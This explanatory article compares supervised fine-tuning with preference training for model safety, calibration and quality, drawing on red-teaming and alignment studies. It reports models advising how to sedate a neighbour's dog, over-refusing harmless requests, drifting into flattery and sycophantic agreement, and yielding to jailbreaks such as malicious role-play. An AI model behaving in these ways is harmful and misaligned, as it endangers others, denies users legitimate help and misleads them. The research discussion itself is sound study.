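# Which alignment properties supervised fine-tuning cannot capture: adversarial safety, long-dialogue robustness, calibration and subjective quality

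## What do supervised fine-tuning and preference training each do to a model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training are two ways to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. In SFT, the model learns to copy example answers written by people or other models. In preference training, it learns from a judge's choices between two or more answers to the same prompt. Developers usually apply SFT first, then preference training. Many researchers think that copying examples cannot by itself give a model adversarial safety, long-dialogue robustness, calibration or subjective quality, and that these require preference data.

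One is safety against adversarial prompts, which are worded to draw out a harmful answer. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model of the same name by SFT alone and asked it what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog that would "look natural". The model suggested a sedating antihistamine and then discussed dosing.

Another is reliability over a long conversation: in six of ten test dialogues, LIMA failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges.

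Hedging means expressing doubt or declining to answer when the model may be wrong. It belongs with calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA put 600 factual questions to DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The model got 45% right and hedged on only about 4% of the questions it missed. DeepSeek had used a good deal of reinforcement learning on its V4 models, so this failure is not unique to SFT.

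The remaining property is subjective quality. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One describes how air scatters short wavelengths, and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". The second answer contains nothing false and keeps to the requested length, but few readers would choose it.

### Copying an answer

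Pretraining comes before either method. It trains a network on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) to predict the next one. The resulting base model continues text instead of answering it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of Italy?", which a base model may follow with more quiz questions.

For SFT, developers collect prompts and pair each with a good answer. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and built a set of roughly 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations. They used it as the first step towards InstructGPT, the model whose recipe most later work adapts. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the answer:

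$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^*_t$ is token $t$ of the demonstration, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the demonstration. The sum runs over answer tokens only. The objective improves only when the demonstrated text becomes more probable.

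Take the prompt "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" and two candidate answers:

- **A:** "Ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure drugs, so ask a pharmacist about yours."
- **B:** "Ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure drugs, so take it as the packet directs."

Suppose a contractor wrote A. SFT raises the probability of each token in A given the tokens before it, starting with "Ibuprofen", then "can", then "weaken". Every token has the same weight in the training loss, although "can weaken" determines whether the advice is sound and the comma after "drugs" has no effect on it. The loss doesn't include B. B's probability may fall, because making "can" more likely after "Ibuprofen" makes other continuations less likely overall. It may also rise, because B starts with the same word and shares the phrase "blood-pressure drugs, so".

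A model's loss on held-out demonstrations is a loose guide to the quality of its answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models' loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, yet people liked the answers better after more passes, and they trained for sixteen. They chose their final SFT model using scores from a reward model trained on preference data, so even the best-known SFT baseline depends partly on preferences. With LIMA, Zhou and colleagues also saw answers improve as loss worsened, and they decided when to stop training by reading outputs.

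### Learning from a comparison

Preference training in its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with the SFT model writing several answers to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. People often find it easier to compare answers than to write expert demonstrations, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) cites this as a reason the field turned to preference data. The labels are noisy, however. OpenAI's trained labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

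The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the careful ibuprofen answer scores one point higher than the careless one, the formula predicts that 73% of judges will pick it.

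Nobody observes the scores, so developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. With $y_w$ for the winning answer in a pair and $y_l$ for the losing one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference, so the preference data determine only the difference between A's score and B's. The data don't show whether either is good enough to send to a patient. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they learned from 72% of the time and those of other labelers 70% of the time, close to the rate at which people agree with each other.

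Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then uses this score. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (PPO, in OpenAI's case) shifts the model towards higher-scoring answers. The full objective has a brake on it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

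The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model drifts into text that the reward model scores unreliably. Lambert lists padding, flattery and over-refusal as results, where over-refusal means refusing harmless requests such as how to kill a Linux process. In the OpenAI set-up, each episode ended after a single answer, so the reward could not reflect how the conversation went afterwards.

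The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of $\beta$ easy to see:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the ibuprofen case, with a one-point gap and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the SFT model wrote the two equally often, after preference training it would write A about seven times for every B. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so the model would almost never write B.

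Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run this solution backwards and read the score off the model's own probabilities: $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only differences between scores, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with no separate reward model and no generation during training. This is direct preference optimization (DPO):

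$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $s_\theta(y)$ is the score that the model's probabilities imply for an answer $y$. It is positive if the model assigns the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it assigns a lower one.

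Each update pushes the probability of the winning answer up and that of the losing answer down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. If 73 of 100 judges pick A over B, the average loss is lowest when the odds of A over B have moved by the same factor of 7.4. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall while A becomes less likely, provided that B's probability drops faster.

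The plainest difference from SFT is that preference training also uses the second answer, B. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning author, writes that a demonstration "does not identify which parts distinguish it from another acceptable answer". A pair identifies those parts only if its two answers differ in few respects. When one answer is shorter, friendlier and more accurate than the other, the preference doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice. Raschka also thinks that SFT is enough for many matters of style, and would add preference training only for a measured failure that pairs capture well.

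### Rewards without a comparison

Reinforcement learning does not need preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the answer is correct, for example by running tests on code or checking a sum. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers chose RLVR over RLHF because every prompt in their set could be checked this way, so they did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

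A program can't grade the ibuprofen answers, but a judge model can score them against written criteria. In this approach, called rubrics as rewards, developers write criteria for each prompt, and the judge scores each answer separately instead of comparing A with B. The criteria here might be that the answer mentions the interaction, sends the user to a pharmacist, and stays under fifty words. A meets all three, and B meets only the last. *PaperGym* (2026) applies this approach to research plans. *Kimi K2* (2025) combined checked answers with a rubric that the model applies to its own outputs.

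Training with a rubric relies on someone's judgement of whether an answer is good or bad, but not on a judgement of which answer is better. If such training made a model safer, that would be evidence that copying example answers is not enough, but it would not show that comparisons are necessary.

RLHF also differs from ordinary SFT in where the training data come from. It uses on-policy data, meaning answers the model has just generated during training, while demonstrations normally come from elsewhere. Replacing SFT with RLHF therefore changes both the loss and the source of the data. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning changes the data but keeps the SFT loss. The model generates, say, ten answers to the ibuprofen question and trains on the one that a reward model scores highest. The data are then on-policy, and the selection reflects preferences.

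*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that SFT on only those of a model's own answers that pass a check updates the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If $N_+$ of the model's $N$ answers pass, the two updates differ only in size, by the factor $N_+/N$. Whether an experiment is labeled "SFT" or "RL" therefore matters less than who wrote the answers and how they were selected.

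| Method | What the model learns from | Whose answers | Does it use comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations to copy | Usually other writers' | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Its own best-scoring answers, to copy | The model's own | Yes, if the scorer is a reward model |
| RLHF | Reward-model scores | The model's own, fresh at each step | Yes, through the reward model |
| DPO | Pairs of winning and losing answers | A fixed set, sometimes from the SFT model | Yes, directly |
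| RLVR | A program's verdict | The model's own | No |
| Rubric rewards | Scores against written criteria | The model's own | Usually not |

### The case for examples alone

The best-known argument that preference training adds little is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the base model can already write in many styles, including that of a helpful expert, and later training teaches it which one to use. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align it.

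Zhou and colleagues tested this with 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. They then trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on these examples using only the SFT loss. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. In side experiments on a smaller model, using up to sixteen times more data of the same kind did not improve results, but filtering the answers for quality did.

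There is much less evidence on safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It failed more often when the malice was implicit, as with the dog. Zhou and colleagues wrote most of the wider test set themselves. They also reported no scores on these prompts for models with preference training, so the 80% can't be compared with those models' results. They concede that "an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak response".

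That concession is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the hypothesis. A model can do very well on average over ordinary prompts and still behave badly in the worst cases, which are what matter for adversarial safety. The hypothesis could still be true as a claim about where knowledge comes from. Lambert accepts that version, describing post-training as drawing out what the base model already contains, but rejects the idea that this is "just style transfer", because simple recipes leave much of the base model's ability unused.

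### How laboratories combine the stages

In technical reports from 2025 and 2026, few laboratories rely on demonstrations alone, and few still follow OpenAI's three steps. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran SFT, then two stages of reinforcement learning, the main one on checked answers, and then RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality. The smaller model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) went through SFT, then on-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward models, checkers and task success. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model supplies the probabilities it should have given each token. This is another way to get on-policy data without comparisons in that step.

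For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA trained one such teacher for alignment. Its answers were compared with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the reward was an average over rubric criteria, which puts the method somewhere between a preference and a written rule. The finished Super model abstained on 70% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, versus 4% for DeepSeek's model. That result can't be attributed to preference training, because the engineers also mixed in separate training on when to abstain.

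DeepSeek departed furthest from the earlier method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where it dropped conventional reward models that output a single score. For tasks that a program cannot check, the model itself judges answers against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments, using only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek fine-tunes specialist models for different fields, trains them further in this way, and then distils more than ten of them into the final model.

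In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Olmo team kept a DPO stage between SFT and RLVR but changed its main purpose from closer agreement with human values to better reasoning. They found that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B "outright hurts" their SFT model, and took this as a sign that imitation was nearing its limit. DPO still helped when the two responses in each pair had a clear gap in capability. Few of the preference judgements came from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO data included 125,000 pairs chosen by a heuristic and 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1. It also found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user for the sake of it, more than doubled after DPO. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training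 on the heuristic pairs alone.

A model trained without reinforcement learning can also inherit some of its effects. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models. Two of them, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, had SFT but no reinforcement learning, and three others had SFT after reinforcement learning, the reverse of the usual order. The SFT demonstrations came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. At least the DeepSeek model had been trained with rubric-guided reinforcement learning, so the judgements that shaped its answers can also influence a model that learns to copy them.

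## Why might copying good answers leave something out?

A model trained on DeepSeek's answers copies the results of DeepSeek's judgements, but its training data do not contain the judgements themselves. The general argument against relying on demonstrations starts from the fact that an answer shows what a good response looks like, but not when that kind of response is no longer right.

### A behaviour and its boundary

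John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made this argument about factual errors in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. Berkeley News published the recording as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he wanted fine-tuning data to include answers that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. A model can learn these behaviours by copying, but he argued that it does not learn when to use them, and he looked to reinforcement learning to teach these "behavioral boundaries".

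A few hundred demonstrations may be enough to teach a model what a refusal sounds like. But if the model hasn't also learned which requests it should refuse, it turns down harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process.

SFT does carry some information about boundaries, because it trains the model on answers to particular prompts. A refusal to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, together with a helpful answer about one's own lock, gives the model an example on each side of the boundary. Developers can add more such examples as long as they know which side each request falls on. For safety they often know, and the harder task is to foresee how attackers will word their requests. For factual questions, the boundary is between what this particular model knows and what it doesn't, which a contractor can't see. The argument that SFT teaches models to make things up depends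 on this gap in the contractor's knowledge. Schulman's distinction is therefore stronger for hedging than for refusals.

Schulman did not think the preference training of the time had solved the problem. OpenAI's reward model gave little indication of how much better or more correct the winning answer was. Raters also lacked the information to check some claims, and Schulman worried that they were rewarding "what's convincing, what sounds right".

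### Demonstrations contain no mistakes

Yoav Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) also argued from learning theory that demonstrations are limited because they provide only positive feedback. A careless or hostile teacher can withhold examples and leave the learner with the wrong rule. A learner that can test its own guesses is harder to mislead, as long as the teacher answers truthfully. Since supervised training works well in practice, Goldberg was unconvinced by the more popular complaint that SFT penalizes a model for wording a good answer differently from the demonstration.

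The theory behind this goes back to E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates their results. As an illustration, a learner must eventually settle on the right rule for an endless list of possible requests, which is either "answer everything" or "answer everything except one particular request". The learner sees every permitted request, one at a time.

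A learner that has seen a million permitted requests might guess that the rule is "answer everything". If the true rule has an exception, no later example will reveal the error, because the forbidden request never appears. The learner could instead always treat some request it has not yet seen as the exception. But if the true rule is "answer everything", that request eventually turns up and the learner picks another, so it never settles on the true rule. Labels remove the difficulty, because the learner can guess "answer everything" until it sees a request marked as forbidden.

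Gold proved that labelled examples are enough to learn any rule from a countable collection. Angluin found that positive examples alone are enough exactly when each rule has a finite set of examples that no narrower rule in the collection fully covers. The rule "answer everything" has no such set here, so positive examples alone are not enough.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) that deciding whether a model produces false statements is as hard as identifying the rule in Gold's sense. Detection is therefore impossible for most collections if the detector learns only from true statements, but it is possible for every countable collection if the detector also gets labelled false ones. They present this as theoretical support for RLHF.

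That support is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot has to produce good answers, not identify a rule. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner can keep producing new valid examples after seeing only positive ones. But negative examples matter again if the learner must also cover the whole range of valid outputs. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that this breadth can be impossible with positive examples alone, and that adding negative ones makes it achievable for every countable collection. Over-refusal is a practical parallel. An assistant can stay safe by answering only the most obviously innocent requests, but to help with every harmless request it has to learn which requests are harmful.

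These theorems also concern labels that mark an example as valid or invalid, whereas a preference only ranks two answers. Li and colleagues study pairs in which exactly one item is valid but the learner isn't told which. When the data has no errors, a learner can identify fewer collections of rules from such pairs than from positive examples. They treat "x is better than y" as yet another kind of signal. The theory therefore supports telling a model which answers are wrong, but offers much less guidance on comparisons. It also assumes unlimited data and a learner that must eventually be exactly right, whereas SFT starts from a model whose pretraining text already contained a great deal about what is harmful.

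### How hard does each method push?

A small calculation shows how the missing negative feedback affects training. Treat whole answers to one prompt as options in a single softmax, the function that turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If answer $j$ has logit $z_j$ and probability $p_j$, one step of SFT on a safe demonstration $s$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j=s] - p_j\big)$$

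where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for all others. Each alternative goes down in proportion to the probability it already has. DPO on a pair with winner $s$ and unsafe loser $u$ gives

$$\Delta z_s = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \Delta z_u = -\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the two answers' implied scores. It is zero when training starts at the reference model, so $\sigma(-m)$ is one half. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 1, the changes are:

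| Answer | Probability | Change in logit from SFT | Change in logit from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, as demonstrated | 0.600 | +0.400 | +0.05 |
| Safe, in other words | 0.399 | −0.399 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.05 |

DPO lowers the unsafe logit fifty times as much as SFT does. SFT's much larger effects on the two safe answers mostly cancel, because a later demonstration with the other wording reverses them. Once the demonstrations use the two wordings about as often as the model does, the only consistent effect left is the 0.001 decrease in the unsafe logit.

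SFT's push against an unsafe answer also weakens as the answer becomes less likely. If the answer's probability falls to one in a million, SFT's push falls to 0.000001, while DPO's is still about 0.033, because DPO's push depends on how far the odds have moved from the reference model's. This matters for safety because attackers can try repeatedly. If an unsafe answer has a probability of 0.001, an attacker who samples a thousand answers has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

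DPO's advantage depends on the unsafe answer being in the data. If the pair contains a different bad answer, DPO has no direct push on this one, so SFT's push of 0.001 is larger. In a real network, answers share parameters, so training against one unsafe answer also affects similar ones. Only experiments can show how far that effect extends.

RLHF doesn't automatically share this advantage, because it learns from answers that the model samples, and the unsafe answer appears only once in a thousand samples. If either safe answer earns a reward of 1 and the unsafe one earns 0, the average push on the unsafe logit is 0.001 × 0.999, almost the same as in SFT. Changing the prompt can make more difference than changing the loss. If an attacker's wording raises the unsafe answer's probability to 0.3, SFT on a safe answer to that prompt lowers the unsafe logit by 0.3, six times DPO's initial push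 at the same learning rate.

Lambert and Calandra (2023) point out in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the SFT loss scores tokens, while nearly all evaluations judge the entire output. They also find a mismatch in RLHF, where developers treat a rising reward score as a sign that the model is improving, although the score may not track what users want.

In a real model, pushing down losing answers has a less consistent effect. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each DPO update into the part that raises the winning answer and the part that lowers the losing one, then measures whether each part moves the model towards the answers it gives once fully trained. In Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, the raising part accounted for most of this movement on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from a different dataset,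 the lowering part moved the model away from its final answers early in training and drove it towards them later.

Removing either part while it seemed to be working against the final answers made the model win fewer comparisons, so both were useful throughout. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lowering part may help explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT. They tested this on helpfulness, but rare harmful answers may behave differently.

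Training a model to make rejected answers less probable can also go wrong. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) found that rejected answers can dominate the loss, so DPO often fails to make the preferred answers more probable. Lowering one answer's probability also doesn't specify what should replace it. In the softmax, the lost probability goes mainly to whatever the model already favours, which could be another bad answer.

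### Four ingredients

When a model improves after preference training, any of four ingredients may be responsible:

- **Comparisons:** information about which answers people or judge models think are better.
- **Negative signal:** updates that lower the probability of particular answers.
- **On-policy data:** answers that the model itself generated, including its typical mistakes.
- **Extra prompts:** requests that the SFT data did not cover, often adversarial ones.

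InstructGPT had all four, since its reward model also learned from more than twice as many prompts as its SFT stage used. Other methods combine the first three in different ways, and developers can add prompts to any of these methods.

| Method | Comparisons | Negative signal | On-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the winner of each preference pair | Yes | No | No |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
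| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a reward model | Yes | No | Yes |
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | No | Yes | Yes |

Even DPO can run without anyone's preferences. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) includes a DPO baseline that pairs the known correct answer to a factual question, as the winner, with the most common wrong answer among 16 samples from the base model, as the loser. If that version of DPO beat SFT, the gain would come from the negative signal, because nobody had compared the answers for quality.

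*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined two of the ingredients, on-policy sampling and a negative signal, across toy problems, synthetic language tasks and standard preference datasets. Methods with either one generally beat supervised training on fixed data, and the two had complementary benefits. The advantage was largest when the starting model rarely produced the best answers. When it already produced them often, supervised training on good answers could work well without either ingredient. Generalizing about what SFT can't do is therefore risky, because the same model may often produce a safe answer to a plainly worded harmful request but rarely produce one when an attacker disguises the request.

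### Judged answers, supervised loss

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a useful test case because it keeps the supervised loss but adds a step that scores answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) describes a version called RAFT, which repeatedly samples answers, scores them and trains the model to copy the good ones. Goldberg counts any method with an external scorer as reinforcement learning, so by his definition RAFT is reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning.

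Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with methods that also learn from wrong answers, using mathematics problems with known solutions and four sampled answers per problem. The strongest established method of these was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to the others the model wrote for the same prompt. RAFT++ corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the answers and limits the size of updates. The figures are average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

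| Method | Learns from wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT roughly matched PPO on both models, and RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO. Training on wrong answers sometimes hurt performance. With LLaMA, REINFORCE did worse than plain RAFT, and of the changes tried, dropping problems on which all four answers were wrong helped REINFORCE most.

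The negative signal did help in one respect. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its answers quickly became less varied, its progress slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues think that training against wrong answers keeps the model exploring alternatives.

So most of the improvement in mathematics did not require a loss that makes some answers less likely. The experiment provides little evidence about comparisons, because an automatic checker scored the answers. It also had no group trained on human-written solutions, so it can't show how much of RAFT's gain came from using the model's own answers.

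The result may not carry over to rare unsafe behaviour either. If an unsafe answer has probability 0.001 and the model writes ten answers, all ten are safe about 99% of the time. The scorer then compares only safe answers and gives no direct information about the unsafe one. Adversarial prompts help because they make the unsafe answer common enough to appear among the samples.

### Why reinforcement learning should add nothing

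In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) question whether the reinforcement-learning step should help at all. Standard RLHF first compresses the preference data into a reward model, which can lose information but cannot add any. It then trains the language model on its own fresh answers, but the same reward model labels them, so they contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same model if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

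Both of those methods use preference data, so the theorem doesn't show that SFT on demonstrations is equivalent to RLHF. Swamy and colleagues also analyzed self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which uses no judge and treats demonstrations as preferred to the model's own samples. They proved that for a linear version of the SPIN loss, the average update is identical to SFT's.

In the softmax example, penalizing each answer as often as the model samples it pushes every answer down in proportion to its probability, which SFT already does. Penalizing the model's own samples therefore adds nothing on average here unless something distinguishes the bad samples from the good ones.

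In practice, online training, which uses fresh answers, tends to beat offline training, which uses a fixed set. Swamy and colleagues tested this with Pythia models that summarize Reddit posts, using DPO for both methods to keep the optimizer constant. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post, and made new pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. GPT-4o judged the results, and online training won by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of preference data.

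They considered several explanations and found problems with each:

- **Staying close to the starting model:** both versions had the same penalty for moving away from it, and the gap remained.
- **More training examples:** nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training hardly improved the summaries.
- **Broader data for the reward model:** online training still improved the DPO model when all the preference data came from a single SFT model.
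- **Better generalization by reward models:** separate reward models did rank unseen summaries more accurately than the scores implied by DPO, but this leaves open why they should, given the same data and starting point.

Their explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than generating. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reached the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simpler rule from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then searches only for behaviour that scores well under that rule. DPO has to learn the turn-by-turn behaviour directly from the preference pairs. With unlimited data, DPO's disadvantage should disappear.

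Two findings fit this account. First, reward models much smaller than the summarizing model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as large ones did, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Second, online training had little or no advantage on tasks where judging should be no easier than generating. It improved results by at most about one percentage point when the summaries were only two words long, and not at all when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary.

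The ROUGE-L test is weaker evidence than the two-word test, because a reward model that can't predict the hidden reference would be a poor guide under any of the explanations. All the experiments also concerned summarization. If the explanation holds more widely, learned judges should help most with faults that are easy to recognize but hard to avoid, such as giving sedative doses for a neighbour's dog. They should help less with hedging, because grading it requires determining whether the answer is true.

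## What is the evidence that resisting adversarial prompts needs preference training?

Harmful answers are usually easier to recognize than to prevent, so we might expect preference training to improve safety. The improvement is hard to measure because the failures that matter are rare. In *Llama 2*, the report on Meta's second family of open models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) call safety "inherently a long-tail problem", meaning that its difficulty lies in a small number of very specific cases. If one plausible request in a thousand draws a harmful answer from a model, a test of 200 random requests has about an 82% chance of missing the fault. Attackers don't choose requests at random, and they can reuse and share any wording that works.

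Developers therefore look for failures through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to draw harmful outputs from a model. They then train the model to avoid those outputs. Researchers call an attack that gets past safety training a jailbreak, and they measure a model's weakness by its attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts to which it gives a harmful answer. Some attacks disguise the purpose of a request, some try to persuade the model, and some add text found by automated search.

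### Anthropic's red-teaming study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic study that paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attempts, most of them one to four exchanges long. At each turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, so the attacks also produced preference data. Anthropic used part of this data to train a reward model that scored how harmless an answer was.

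The workers attacked four kinds of assistant without knowing which one they had. Anthropic built each kind in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- **Plain:** a pretrained model that had seen one sample conversation in its prompt.
- **Prompted:** the same model with 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- **Rejection sampling:** the prompted model wrote 16 answers, and the worker saw only the two that the reward model scored as least harmful.
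- **RLHF:** the prompted model after RLHF with the same reward model.

The study's best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to provoke into harmful responses as their size increased, while the other three kinds showed no such trend. The trend appears in the harmlessness scores, which came from the reward model that RLHF had trained the assistants to satisfy, but workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any kind of assistant.

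On both measures, the longer prompt made little difference and rejection sampling made a large one. At 52 billion parameters, rejection sampling and RLHF scored equally on harmlessness. Rejection sampling took place while the assistant was answering and left the underlying model unchanged, so preference judgements could make an assistant much harder to attack without any reinforcement learning. Some of that resistance was probably evasiveness, which Ganguli and colleagues noticed in the rejection-sampling assistants' answers.

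Anthropic did not test a model trained on human-written demonstrations of safe answers, so the study is good evidence that preference training improves on prompting but little evidence about whether SFT would have done worse. The success ratings were also noisy. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Every kind of assistant still produced some very harmful answers. Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would behave offensively if they asked it to play a malicious character, a type of attack missing from the published data.

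### Llama 2's switch to RLHF

Meta started with demonstrations. Its annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote the safe and helpful answer the model should give. The model learned quickly from these examples, and its safe answers were soon more detailed than the average annotator's. After collecting only a few thousand demonstrations, the team switched entirely to RLHF for safety.

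Touvron and colleagues said they used RLHF to teach the model to write more nuanced responses. They mention resistance to attack as an added benefit, writing that RLHF "may make the model more robust to jailbreak attempts". They do not report that SFT had failed to provide this resistance.

For safety RLHF, annotators picked the safest of several answers to each adversarial prompt, and a separate reward model learned from their choices. Touvron and colleagues then compared two versions of the chat model, one with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage and one without. The version with adversarial prompts gave fewer answers with very low safety scores, while its helpfulness scores were about the same.

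Both versions had been through RLHF, so the comparison shows the value of adversarial prompts within RLHF, but not that preferences work better than demonstrations. As at Anthropic, the reward model that graded the answers had also supplied the reward in training. The report does contrast SFT and RLHF directly, but on only one prompt, where an early SFT version writes a scam email on request and a later RLHF version refuses. Those two versions are also several rounds of development apart.

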